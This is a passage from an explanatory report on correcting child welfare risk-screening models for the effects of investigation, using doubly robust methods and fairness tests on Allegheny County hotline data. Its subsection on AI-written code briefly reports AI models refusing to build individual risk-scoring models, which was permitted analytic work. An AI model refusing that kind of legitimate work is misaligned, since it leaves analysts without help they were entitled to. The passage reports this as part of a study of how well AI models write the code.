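2. Apply this first model to every past family, including those the agency screened in. This gives 120 families a risk of 60% and 80 families a risk of 20%.
3. Fit a second model that predicts these risks from only the permitted features. Since the 200 families look the same to it, it gives them all the average, 44%.

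The agency uses only the second model during calls. The screener still cannot get a separate estimate for an alarming call, but the score is right on average for families with these administrative records. Guessing the missing fact from the permitted features would not help a one-stage model, because the guess would add no information.

The simple version of this method, which the researchers call the "plug-in" approach, depends entirely on the first model being accurate. Their preferred version replaces the predicted risks in step 2 with doubly robust labels, which are calculated using estimates of both s0 and pi from the call content. The full procedure divides the data into three parts so that neither model labels families it has memorized. It fits the outcome model on one part, the propensity model on another and the final model on the third, then rotates the parts and averages the three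 final models.

In one set of simulations, the average squared error was 16.6 for the one-stage model, 12.3 for the plug-in approach and 11.1 for the doubly robust approach. In another set, which used random forests, the one-stage model did best when the missing facts had little influence on decisions, because imprecise estimation then caused more error than leaving the facts out. The extra stage is therefore most useful when the analyst has reason to think that the missing facts strongly influenced decisions.

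The researchers also tested the methods on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline, treating race and the allegations in the call as information the final model could not use. The models predicted whether a family would be offered services if the agency screened in the call. The "decision of interest" was therefore to investigate, so this test did not estimate baseline risk.

| Method | Average squared error | 95% confidence interval |
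|---|---|---|
| One-stage model | 0.290 | 0.287 to 0.293 |
| Plug-in | 0.249 | 0.246 to 0.251 |
| Doubly robust | 0.248 | 0.245 to 0.250 |

Both two-stage methods reduced the error by about 14%, with no clear difference between them. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova suggest these methods could help workers identify children at risk. However, a model that gave every family a 50% chance of services would have an average squared error of 0.25. By this measure, the two-stage models were barely better than an uninformative guess, and the one-stage model was worse. The models could still be useful for ranking families, which squared error does not measure directly. The result is good evidence that ignoring race and the allegations distorted the one-stage model, but weak evidence that the two-stage models were accurate enough to use.

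### When AI systems write the code

An agency analyst may now ask an AI system to write the modelling code, in which case the choice among these procedures depends partly on the request. In the study of AI-written code described earlier, Zhang and Coston counted code as valid if it trained on screened-out cases, weighted those cases by the inverse of their chance of being screened out, or used T as an input set to 0.

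Without guidance in the prompt, the earlier models never wrote valid code for the child welfare task, and in 11 responses the AI declined to build a model that scores individual children. The newer models wrote valid code in fewer than a quarter of their responses. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 24 of its 30 responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 and GPT-6 Sol in 3, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

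Of the 86 responses from the newer models that named the problem but did not fix it, 63 included a warning that the predictions were not estimates of risk without intervention. An analyst could have caught the mistake by reading the explanation carefully, but running the code alone would have produced an observational model.

The plain-language prompt, which worked much better, explained that the agency wanted to screen in high-risk cases, that those cases might receive services, and that screening in might have a protective effect. With this prompt, all 150 child welfare responses from the newer models used a valid procedure, compared with 51% of responses from the earlier models. Among these earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 almost always used a valid procedure, while GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

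This prompt gave the AI a strong hint to treat the screening decision differently from the other inputs, which an ordinary description might not do. It specified that the AI could use the decision in training, but that the finished model should not require it as an input because the decision comes after the score. An agency that described only its services and goals might get less reliable code.

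When the prompt told the AI to train the risk model only on screened-out cases, 174 of 175 responses from the earlier generation of AI models and all 150 from the newer generation were valid. Only 7 of the 174 valid responses from the earlier models named any assumption behind this procedure, such as the absence of hidden confounding. Among the newer models, 54 of 150 did, and 29 of those came from Claude Opus 5.5.

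Zhang and Coston did not run any of the code, so they did not measure how accurate the resulting models would be. They used another AI model to judge the responses. In their main check on the newer models, it agreed with an author about whether the code was valid in 104 of 105 cases. They recommend that analysts state the target, the assumptions and the training population in the request, then check which records the code uses.

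## How the corrected model is tested, and what Allegheny's data showed

Analysts usually test a risk model by scoring past cases that they left out when fitting it, then comparing the scores with what happened afterwards. This can show that a model has memorized its training data, but it doesn't reveal errors caused by the effects of treatment. The held-back cases come from the same agency and years as the training data, so investigations changed their outcomes too.

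### Why an ordinary test favors the observational model

Suppose an analyst measures accuracy by average squared error, the average of (Y − s)², where s is the model's score. Among families with the same recorded features, this error has two parts:

average of (Y − s)² = variance of Y + (E[Y | X] − s)²

The score doesn't affect the first part, the variance of Y. The second part is zero only if the score equals E[Y | X], which is what the observational model estimates. A perfect model of baseline risk has s = E[Y0 | X], so its second part is the square of the treatment error derived earlier, and the model looks worse the more the agency helped families.

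For the earlier type A and type B families, the baseline risks are 0.60 and 0.30, and the recorded rates are 0.24 and 0.295. With equal numbers of each type, the errors are:

| Average squared error | Observational model | Correct model of baseline risk |
|---|---|---|
| Against recorded outcomes (Y) | 0.195 | 0.260 |
| Against baseline outcomes (Y0) | 0.290 | 0.225 |

An analyst can calculate only the first row from the records.

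*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) reports the same reversal in 10,000 simulated data sets. Each had 1,000 people, about half of whom received a treatment that lowered a numerical outcome by 3 points. One regression model ignored the treatment, while another used only untreated people, weighted to represent everyone. The model that ignored treatment had the smaller error when tested against recorded outcomes, 2.9 compared with 5.5. But its error was 3.6 and the other model's was 1.0 when they were tested against the outcomes people would have had without treatment.

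A correct model can also appear to overestimate risk. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* simulated this by fitting a model to untreated people and testing it on a group in which half received a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome. When people at higher risk were more likely to be treated, only 76 outcomes occurred for every 100 predicted, and the model's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63. When a stronger treatment reached three quarters of the group, only 49 outcomes occurred for every 100 predicted. An agency might respond by scaling the scores down to match, which would put the treatment error back into the model. The study advises against this adjustment, known as recalibration.

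The AUC has a similar weakness. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) studied the average of a model's AUCs in the treated and untreated halves of a randomized trial. This average depends on the model's true AUC and on how its scores relate to the effect of treatment, and it rises if the model gives low scores to the people whom treatment helps most. Chen and colleagues prove that the average can favor the wrong model only if that model has this tendency more than its rival. Observational models are prone to it because they learn from records in which those people did well.

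### Three ways to test a model of baseline risk

Coston and colleagues compared three ways of testing a hotline model. Let F = 1 if the model flags a family and F = 0 if it does not. For baseline risk, the accuracy measures defined earlier become:

- Recall: E[F | Y0 = 1].
- Precision: E[Y0 | F = 1].
- Calibration: E[Y0 | r1 ≤ s ≤ r2], which should be close to the middle of the range from r1 to r2.

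The ordinary test uses **recorded outcomes**, with Y in place of Y0 for every family. This is wrong for every treated family whose outcome the agency changed.

Testing only on screened-out cases avoids that error because Y equals Y0 for each of them. But these families are not typical of everyone reported to the hotline, so a model may do well on them and badly on the rest.

The **doubly robust** test covers all families. It replaces each recorded outcome with the doubly robust label described in the previous section. If L is that label, then:

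**Recall = sum of (F × L) ÷ sum of L**

**Precision = sum of (F × L) ÷ sum of F**

**Calibration = average of L among families with scores between r1 and r2**

These are the ordinary formulas with L instead of Y. For the false positive rate, the analyst replaces L with 1 − L in the recall formula. Calculating recall and the false positive rate at every cut-off gives the AUC.

The table shows the results of each test on 1,000 type A and 1,000 type B families, with the same screen-in rates as before. The correct model flags type A, and the observational model flags type B.

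| Test | Recall, correct model | Precision, correct model | Recall, observational model | Precision, observational model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values for Y0 | 67% | 60% | 33% | 30% |
| Recorded outcomes | 45% | 24% | 55% | 29.5% |
| Screened-out cases only | 18% | 60% | 82% | 30% |
| Doubly robust | 67% | 60% | 33% | 30% |

When the models are tested on recorded outcomes, the observational model looks better on both precision and recall. When they are tested only on screened-out cases, precision is correct, but the observational model appears to have far better recall. This is because the agency screened out only 100 type A families, so most of the bad outcomes among screened-out families belong to type B. The doubly robust estimates match the true values if the method's assumptions hold.

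The evidence in the doubly robust test comes from the recorded outcomes of screened-out families, which enter through the correction. If an analyst left out the correction and used the predicted baseline risk as the label for every family, they would be testing the counterfactual model against its own predictions, and it would seem perfectly calibrated however wrong it was.

As in training, the models used to calculate a family's label should not be fitted to that family's outcome. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova therefore fit them on one half of the test cases, calculate the corrected errors on the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

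The doubly robust test is less precise than a test on known baseline outcomes would be. In the previous section's example of 100 families with a baseline risk of 0.6, the labels were 0.5, 3.0 or −2.0. With 1,000 such families, the 95% margin of error for their average baseline risk would be about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 if the analyst could see every family's Y0.

Boyer and colleagues ran a second simulation to check how well the combination protects against errors in the supporting models. The model under test had a true AUC of 0.784 among untreated people, and the ordinary test gave 0.742. When they deliberately used the wrong kind of propensity model, a test that relied on weighting alone gave 0.762, while the doubly robust test gave 0.782. When both supporting models were wrong, every version of the test was biased. More flexible supporting models brought the doubly robust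 estimate back to the true value of 0.784.

### A simulation with known answers

Coston and colleagues first tried the three tests on artificial data, where they knew both Y0 and Y1 for every case. Each of the 100,000 cases had one numerical risk factor and belonged to one of two groups. Treatment cut everyone's risk to a tenth of its baseline. People at higher risk were more likely to be treated, and so were members of one group, 71% of whom were treated, compared with 40% of the other.

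The average baseline outcome was 0.40, and the average under treatment was 0.04. With 55% of cases treated, the average recorded outcome was 0.17, less than half the baseline average.

The size of the gap is not the only problem for an observational model here. In the group that received less treatment, each person's chance of treatment was equal to their baseline risk, p. The recorded rate among people with that risk was therefore

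p × 0.1p + (1 − p) × p = p − 0.9p²

The recorded rate rises until baseline risk reaches about 56%, and then falls. A person with a baseline risk of 90% had the same recorded rate, about 17%, as a person with a baseline risk of 21%.

Coston and colleagues used logistic regression to fit an observational model and a counterfactual model to these data. The observational model seemed better when tested on recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model was better on the true baseline outcomes. The doubly robust test came closest to the result on the true outcomes. The test on untreated cases gave inaccurate curves because it left out the people the observational model misjudged most.

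The researchers repeated the experiment with a treatment that only halved the risk. The two models then had much more similar recall, precision and false positive rates, though the counterfactual model was still better calibrated. The two simpler tests still gave wrong results for calibration and precision.

This simulation was easy for the doubly robust test because no hidden fact influenced treatment, and logistic regression was the right kind of model for both the propensity and the baseline risk. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that simpler corrections would also have worked here. The experiment is good evidence against the ordinary test, which failed even with 100,000 cases and no missing information. But it cannot show how well the doubly robust test works on an agency's records.

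### Results from the hotline

Coston and colleagues tested the corrected model on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline. Each call had over 1,000 features, including the criminal justice, child welfare and behavioral health histories of the people involved. The outcome was re-referral within six months. They used random forests for the observational, counterfactual and propensity models.

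The three tests gave three different answers:

| Test | Ranking of families | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | Observational model better | Observational model well calibrated; counterfactual model seems to overestimate risk |
| Screened-out cases only | About equal | About equal |
| Doubly robust | Counterfactual model better | Counterfactual model well calibrated; observational model underestimates risk |

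The doubly robust result for calibration also held for Black and white families separately.

The two models tied on screened-out cases because the observational model's error is small for those families. The error is the propensity times the effect of treatment, and the propensity is low because screened-out families tend to be of kinds the agency seldom investigated. An agency that ran only this test could conclude in good faith that the correction made no difference. In the doubly robust test, which includes families like those the agency investigated, the observational model was noticeably worse at ranking families than the corrected model.

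But the doubly robust test depends on the same assumptions as the counterfactual model, so it can't show that those assumptions are true. Coston and colleagues used the counterfactual model's score as the predicted baseline risk in the labels. Each screened-in family's label was therefore the model's prediction, and only the screened-out families' labels could reveal its mistakes.

In the earlier example of 100 families who look like the Hales on paper, the agency screened in the 70 in more danger. The counterfactual model gives all 100 a risk of 30%, the rate among the 30 the agency screened out. The average doubly robust label for the 100 families is also 30%, so the model appears perfectly calibrated, although the true baseline risk is 44%. The test would still correctly show that the observational model, which estimates 23%, is worse, but it would make both models look more accurate than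 they are.

An analyst can sometimes detect a faulty correction by correcting the test in several ways and comparing the results. Boyer and colleagues did this for two models of cardiovascular risk without statins, using data from an American study with 4,149 eligible participants. For the model that ignored statins, the average squared error was 0.069 on recorded outcomes. The corrected estimates were 0.086 from modelling the error, 0.109 from weighting and 0.090 from the doubly robust method. These three estimates should agree if the supporting models are right, so the researchers concluded that at least one of those models was probably wrong. Coston and colleagues published only the doubly robust version for the hotline. Agreement among the three would not rule out hidden confounding, which affects them all.

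A randomized trial would provide a more independent test. If an agency decided by lottery which reports to screen out, the screened-out families would be typical of all those in the lottery, so an analyst could test a model on their recorded outcomes without correction. Chen and colleagues recommend using trials this way and propose a method that needs fewer people to compare models reliably because it also draws on the treated group. They note that temporarily pausing an intervention would serve the same purpose but is hard to arrange.

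A child protection agency couldn't leave a child in apparent danger to run a test. It might be able to use a lottery for reports on which experienced screeners disagree, but the results would apply only to reports of that kind.

### Whether the scores agree with later decisions

Coston and colleagues also compared the scores with social workers' later decisions about services and placement. If workers are reasonably good at judging risk, placed children should have the highest scores, followed by children in served families, then those the agency only investigated, and finally those it screened out.

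The counterfactual model's scores followed this order. The observational model gave high scores to a larger share of screened-out cases than of any other group, including the placed children.

The researchers then tested how well each model's re-referral score predicted the two later decisions among investigated cases. About 14% of these cases led to a placement and 41% to services.

| Decision predicted | AUC, observational model | AUC, counterfactual model |
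|---|---|---|
| Placement | 0.48 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.49) | 0.62 (0.61 to 0.63) |
| Services | 0.40 (0.39 to 0.41) | 0.63 (0.61 to 0.67) |

The observational model has an AUC of 0.40, which means it gives a served family a lower risk score than an unserved one about 60% of the time, even though the agency's staff thought the served families needed help.

Coston and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the agency flagged half of all reports, about the share it was screening in. The observational model would catch just over half of the cases that led to a placement, about as many as flagging reports at random. The counterfactual model would catch 73%. The gap between the models was even larger for cases that led to services.

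Placement normally follows an investigation, so the screeners had already screened in essentially all of the cases that ended in placement. An agency that followed the counterfactual model without any human judgment would have closed 27% of them. The 73% therefore doesn't show that the model would do better than the screeners, and these data can't show how many children the screeners missed whom the model would have caught.

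These comparisons also treat workers' decisions as a guide to risk, and workers can be wrong. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes training hotline models partly on screeners' decisions, in cases where different screeners seem to judge alike. The paper warns that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that outcome data alone cannot show whether they do. A model that agreed with biased decisions would do well in the comparison by Coston and colleagues. Both models in that comparison used workers' ratings of risk and danger, which probably helped the counterfactual model match what workers did next. Because the observational model had the same ratings, they do not explain why it did so much worse.

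De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that screeners treated some cases as high-risk even though a model that predicted placement did not rate them that way. An agency can respond to a serious problem without removing the child, so the result for services is a useful addition to the one for placement. It covers many families whom the agency tried to help at home.

The two models' results are more convincing together than either is alone. The counterfactual model learned only from families the agency had left alone, and it gave served families higher scores. The features typical of served families therefore went with more new reports when nobody investigated, but with fewer in the records as a whole. The agency's response is the most likely reason for the difference. If the reason were that workers serve families with severe problems that seldom lead to new calls, a good counterfactual model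 would have ranked those families low too. Hidden confounding of the expected kind would work against this pattern, since screeners who left only the safer families alone would have lowered the risk that the counterfactual model assigned to these features.

However, fewer new reports do not necessarily mean less harm. Once a child has moved to a foster home, people have less reason to report conditions at the family's home. Neighbors or teachers who know that a family has a caseworker may take their concerns to the caseworker instead of the hotline. Either effect would lower recorded re-referral and contribute to the observational model's poor results, even if the services had achieved little.

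### The estimated effect of screening in

In the same hotline data, Zhang and Coston (2026) found a recorded re-referral rate of 0.25. They estimated that the rate would have been 0.30 if the agency had screened out every report and 0.20 if it had screened in every report. On these estimates, screening in ten families prevents one new report within six months.

The average recorded rate is 5 percentage points below the average baseline risk. The agency screened in about half of the reports, so the error formula implies an effect of about −10 points on the families it screened in (−0.05 ÷ 0.5). The same calculation, using the gap between 0.25 and 0.20, implies that investigating the screened-out families would also have had an effect of about −10 points. These estimates show no sign that screeners picked out the families who would benefit most, though rounding could hide a difference of a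 few points.

Zhang and Coston reported these averages to explain how they built their synthetic records, and gave no margins of error. The estimates also assume no hidden confounding. If the families screeners chose were in more danger than their records suggested, the true baseline rate was above 0.30 and investigations prevented more new reports than estimated. The 0.20 already includes any extra calls caused by closer watching, so the figures describe the net effect on calls. The synthetic records have a larger average effect of 20 points, which is not the county's.

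An average error of 5 points could produce an AUC of 0.40 because the error may be much larger for some families than for others. If the whole effect of screening in came from the 41% of investigated cases that received services, it would average about 24 points in those cases. If the model underestimated risk by that much for the kinds of families the agency nearly always investigated, it could easily rank them below families with less need.

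### How these results bear on the county's own tool

Coston and colleagues trained the observational model in this study on all reports to predict re-referral. It is not the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, whose designers trained Version 2 only on investigated cases to predict placement. The 0.48 therefore does not measure how well the tool predicts placement. The counterfactual model's 0.62 also does not show that it could match the tool at predicting placement, since it was trained on a different outcome under a different decision.

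Coston and colleagues did not test a screened-in-only model of re-referral, which would have been closer to the county's approach, but the 2026 averages allow a rough guess at its calibration. Without hidden confounding, such a model estimates the risk if screened in, which averages 0.20. It would therefore underestimate baseline risk by 10 points on average, twice as much as the observational model.

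A screened-in-only model could still rank families better than an observational model. Suppose investigations cut every family's risk by 10 percentage points. One group of families has a baseline risk of 35%, and the agency screens in 90% of them. Another group has a baseline risk of 30%, and the agency screens in 10%. An observational model predicts 26% for the first group and 29% for the second, which is the wrong order. A screened-in-only model predicts 25% and 20%, which are both too low but in the right order.

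## How treatment effects distort comparisons between racial groups

An observational model's error is the share of families the agency screened in for investigation multiplied by the effect of investigating them. Before Allegheny County had a screening tool, it screened in a larger share of reports about Black children than of reports about white children. The error can therefore differ by race even if investigations help both groups equally, and this difference can distort any test for racial bias that relies on recorded outcomes.

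### Two groups with the same baseline risk

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports about each of two groups. In each group, 400 families would have a new report if the agency screened them out. The agency screens in 70% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, regardless of risk, and an investigation prevents half of the new reports that would otherwise occur.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 40% | 40% |
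| Screened in | 70% | 40% |
| New reports prevented | 140 | 80 |
| New reports recorded | 260 | 320 |
| Recorded rate | 26% | 32% |

Group 1 looks safer only because the agency investigated it more often.

Suppose a model predicts baseline risk perfectly and flags exactly the 400 families in each group who would have a new report without an investigation. An auditor who checks the flags against the records will find a precision of 65% for group 1 and 80% for group 0. The false positive rate will be 19% for group 1 (140 of 740) and 12% for group 0 (80 of 680). The auditor could easily conclude that the model is biased against group 1, even though every false positive is a family for whom an investigation prevented a new report.

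### Three measures of fairness

Coston and colleagues examined three of the most common measures for comparing groups. Let A be the group a family belongs to, and let F = 1 if the model flags the family. Each measure has one version for recorded outcomes and another for baseline outcomes.

| Measure | What must be the same in both groups | On recorded outcomes | On baseline outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
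| Base-rate parity | The rate of bad outcomes | E[Y \| A] | E[Y0 \| A] |
| Predictive parity | The rate of bad outcomes among flagged families, and among unflagged ones | E[Y \| F, A] | E[Y0 \| F, A] |
| Equalized odds | Recall and the false positive rate | E[F \| Y, A] | E[F \| Y0, A] |

The perfect model in the example satisfies all three measures on Y0 and none of them on Y.

Some researchers use "counterfactual fairness" differently, to mean that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Coston and colleagues think applying that standard here would be harmful. They give the example of a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A school that treated her as if she had always been a boy might decide that she did not need a tutor.

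### Why equal recorded rates seldom mean equal baseline risk

An agency might hope that if two groups have the same recorded rate, they also have the same baseline risk. Theorem 1 of Coston and colleagues gives the exact condition for this. It assumes that the agency screened out at least some families of each group and each baseline outcome. If base-rate parity holds on Y, then it holds on Y0 if and only if, for each group a and each outcome y:

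**P(Y1 = y) × P(T = 1 | Y1 = y) − P(Y1 = y | a) × P(T = 1 | Y1 = y, a) = P(Y0 = y) × [P(T = 1 | Y0 = y) − P(T = 1 | Y0 = y, a)]**

For the bad outcome, y = 1, the left side is the share of all families whom the agency screened in and who still had a bad outcome, minus the same share within group a. The right side concerns families who would have a bad outcome if left alone. It takes the agency's screen-in rate for all such families, subtracts its rate for those in group a, and multiplies the difference by the share of all families who would have a bad outcome if left alone.

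The proof uses the fact that every recorded bad outcome belongs either to a screened-in family with Y1 = 1 or to a screened-out family with Y0 = 1. The recorded rate is therefore the sum of these two parts, both for everyone and for group a. If the two sums are equal and baseline risk is also equal, rearranging the terms gives the condition above. The proof holds even if there is hidden confounding.

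Both sides are zero if the groups have the same overall screen-in rate, the same risk under investigation, and the same screen-in rate among families with the same baseline outcome. Otherwise they can match only by coincidence. Coston and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely in child welfare, where research suggests that agencies treat some races more often even at the same true risk.

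The condition fails if group 0 in the example instead has a baseline risk of 32.5%. Its recorded rate then falls to 26%, the same as group 1's, although group 1's baseline risk is still 40%. For group 1, the left side of the condition is −0.0375 and the right side is −0.0488.

Theorem 2 gives a corresponding condition for predictive parity, with every term calculated separately for flagged and unflagged families. Theorem 3 gives one for equalized odds. The independence conditions that would guarantee it include equal recorded rates and equal baseline risk in the two groups.

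### What happened when researchers equalized recorded error rates

Coston and colleagues then applied two standard fairness adjustments to their simulated data, in which the two groups had the same baseline risk but group 1 received treatment far more often than group 0. One adjustment, which reweights the training data until the groups have equal recorded rates, made the groups' baseline rates unequal.

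The other adjustment changes a model's scores to equalize its error rates on recorded outcomes. It uses "generalized" error rates, which need no cut-off. The generalized false negative rate is the average of 1 − s among people with the bad outcome, where s is the score, so it is high when the model gives these people low scores. The generalized false positive rate is the average score among people without the bad outcome.

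| | Group 1, before | Group 0, before | Group 1, after | Group 0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate on Y | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate on Y | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| False negative rate on Y0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| False positive rate on Y0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The adjustment removed a 2-percentage-point gap in the records but created a 6-point gap in the errors that matter for the decision. The result was worse for Group 0, which had received less treatment. Coston and colleagues point out that treatment was beneficial in this simulation, so the adjustment added to an existing disadvantage. Group 0 also had the higher false positive rate after the adjustment, so it would be worse off even if people regarded treatment as a burden.

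The simulated treatment was far stronger than any child welfare service is likely to be. When Coston and colleagues simulated a treatment that cut risk by 70% instead of 90%, the gap after adjustment was only 1 point. They did not try the adjustments on Allegheny's hotline data because the recorded rates and error rates were already similar for Black and white families. The experiment therefore shows that the adjustment can do harm, but not that it has harmed families in Allegheny.

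### Calibration by race in Allegheny's data

The hotline data do show how the choice of test can change a verdict about racial bias. Coston and colleagues checked the calibration of their counterfactual model separately for Black and white families:

- On recorded outcomes, the model was poorly calibrated and seemed to treat the two groups unequally.
- On screened-out cases only, it was well calibrated for both groups.
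- On the doubly robust test, it was also well calibrated for both groups, while the observational model underestimated risk for both.

They attribute the first result to the agency treating Black families more often, which lowered those families' recorded rate. An auditor who saw only that result would probably ask for lower scores for Black families. Those scores would be too low for the families who would be in danger without an investigation. The doubly robust result is the most relevant of the three, but it could mislead if screeners used unrecorded facts differently for Black and white families.

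### Methods that equalize errors on baseline risk

*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a way to build a model that meets one of these measures, equalized odds, on Y0, a method Coston and colleagues did not offer. The paper illustrates the need for it with a school that assigns tutors. In a minority group, 40% of students would fail without a tutor, and 60% of those who would fail already get one. In the majority group, 20% would fail without a tutor, and 40% of those who would fail get one. In both groups, a new model flags 80% of the students who fail and 10% of those who pass, so its error rates on the records are equal.

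If tutoring always works, many students who needed a tutor appear in the records as passing. The model would then flag only 38% of the minority students who need a tutor and 52% of the majority students who do. If the school followed the model, it would tutor fewer of the minority students who need it than it did before, even though the model passed a standard fairness test.

The method adjusts the flags of an existing model and does not need access to its workings:

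1. Estimate the model's false positive and false negative rates on Y0 for each group, using doubly robust labels.
2. Choose the largest gap between the groups that is acceptable for each error rate.
3. Find four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original flag, that keep the gaps within those limits with as few errors as possible.
4. For each new case, set the final flag at random using the relevant probability.

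Mishler and colleagues tested this adjustment on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records on 5,278 people in Florida. Before the adjustment, the estimated false positive rates on Y0 were 43% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants. Afterward they were 39% and 42%. The false negative rates went from 30% for Black defendants and 53% for white defendants to 36% and 41%. The share of wrong predictions rose from 36% to 39%. Mishler and colleagues present this as an illustration, since they had few facts about each defendant and could not tell whether the method's assumptions held.

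A child welfare agency might reasonably object to step 4 because two families of the same race with identical records could get different flags by chance, and because the system has to use each family's race to set the flags.

The researchers also applied the method to Allegheny's hotline data. They first built a model of baseline risk that flagged the riskiest 25% of cases. Its false positive rates for the two racial groups differed by 2 percentage points, give or take 1, and its false negative rates by 9 points, give or take 8. The researchers call these differences small, but a 9-point gap in false negative rates would matter, and the data are too imprecise to rule out a larger one.

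When Mishler and colleagues required gaps of no more than 1 point and counted a missed case as more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the method flagged every family. When they counted a false alarm as more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed case, it flagged almost no one. Both results satisfy equalized odds, but neither would be useful to a call screener. They recommend building the fairness requirement into training instead when no earlier model exists.

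*FADE* (Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) combines many models, old and new, and lets the analyst see how much accuracy is lost at each level of fairness, using recorded or counterfactual outcomes. *Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification* (2023) trains a classifier for potential outcomes under fixed constraints, but leaves general fairness constraints, which are harder to handle, for later work. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) considers fairness in decisions and in their outcomes together. It shows that at most one policy can satisfy both requirements when fairness is defined by comparing people with how they would be in the other group.

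### Racial gaps before and after Allegheny adopted its tool

None of these methods is part of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Screeners can override the tool, so how it changed the treatment of Black and white families is a separate question. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared the Black–white gap before and after the tool's introduction, using 79,725 general protective services referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. It counted a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child.

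This design assumes that the gap would not have changed without the tool. For removals, the researchers could relax this assumption by using the more serious reports, which the county must always investigate, as a comparison group. If another policy had narrowed the racial gap in removals generally, it should have narrowed the gap in those cases too.

| Gap between Black and white referrals | Before the tool (percentage points) | Change (percentage points) |
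|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Screened in, comparing similar referrals with the same Version 3 score | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Child removed within three months, before and after | 3.7 | −1.9 |
| Child removed within three months, with the comparison group | 3.5 | −1.7 |

The screening results are statistically clear, but the last figure is significant only at the 10% level. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no change. The overall screening gap widened again in later years but stayed smaller among referrals with high scores. The high-risk label probably explains much of the effect.

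Two of the three researchers built the tool, as they disclose. An earlier evaluation was less favorable. It found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes across racial or ethnic groups, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), but it followed the tool for only 17 months and could have missed an effect of this size. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports reductions of 83% in the investigation gap for the highest-risk referrals and 73% in the removal gap among screened-in referrals. The better figures to cite are those in the 2026 article, which reports reductions of 65% in the same investigation gap and 48% in the removal gap among all referrals.

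A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer if the groups differ in risk, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated the "unwarranted" gap between Black and white families with the same potential for future maltreatment. This gap fell from 8.8–10.4 points to 6.2–7.2 points.

The outcome behind this estimate is foster care placement within six months if the child is left at home, which is close to, but not the same as, a baseline outcome. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024), an earlier version of the study, counts a screened-out family as having the potential for maltreatment if someone reports it again and a child enters care within six months. The same rule applies to an investigated family whose child at first stays at home. Nobody knows what would have happened to children whom the agency removed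 straight after the investigation, so the researchers calculated the gap under assumptions ranging from all of them being in danger at home to none.

But the treatment error recurs here, because an investigated family whose child never enters care counts as having no such potential, even if services kept the child at home. The county investigated Black families more often, so it may have prevented more placements among them. In that case, the measure understates their risk and makes the unwarranted gap look too large. If investigators remove Black children more readily than white children in similar danger, the measure instead overstates Black families' risk and makes the gap look too small.

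The same difficulty affects the study's evidence that decisions improved. The share of referrals that the county screened out but that led to a removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. This is encouraging, because those children were never investigated after the first call. The share that the county screened in without a removal also fell, from 37.0% to 35.6% for white families and from 42.8% to 41.2% for Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues count these referrals as false positives, so an investigation that brought the Hales evening child care and kept Sam at home would count as a mistake, though they acknowledge that such families may benefit.

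The evaluation measures the tool and its users together. Another study, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, found that if the tool had made the decisions alone, at a similar overall rate, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of other children. An agency that gave its screeners less freedom to override the score could therefore see a wider gap than Allegheny did.

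### Whether the correction would bring more investigations to the same families

Correcting for treatment raises scores most for the kinds of families an agency often investigated and helped. If the agency investigated Black families more often because of bias, the correction might seem to make that bias a reason to investigate them again. This objection is serious because investigations are intrusive and families cannot easily refuse them.

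The correction raises a group's scores only if similar families did worse when the agency left them alone, so frequent investigation does not raise them by itself. If the agency investigated the group needlessly and prevented nothing, the correction is zero. If investigations mainly led to closer watching and more calls, the correction lowers the group's scores.

Correcting for treatment effects would probably make only a small change to the average difference in re-referral risk between Black and white families in Allegheny. Zhang and Coston's 2026 estimates imply that screening in lowered re-referral by about 10 percentage points. If the effect was the same for both races and Black families were screened in 11 points more often, an observational model would underestimate their risk by about 1 point more than white families'. Mishler and colleagues give re-referral rates of 24% for Black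 families and 27% for white families, so the correction would narrow the difference without reversing it. The change could be much larger for particular kinds of family.

The reply does not answer the whole objection, because the correction removes only the effect of the agency's response to a report. If neighbors and teachers are quicker to report a Black family than a white family in the same circumstances, the Black family will have a higher baseline risk of re-referral even though the child is no more likely to be harmed. A model that predicts Y0 perfectly would reproduce that difference. To find out how much of the difference in scores reflects danger to children, an agency would need an outcome that does not depend on who reports the family, such as injuries recorded by hospitals.

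## When unrecorded facts or missing comparison cases defeat the correction

The correction for treatment uses screened-out families to estimate what would have happened to the other families without treatment. It fails if screeners based their decisions on facts that nobody recorded, or if they screened in every family of some kind.

### A warning sign that only the screener heard

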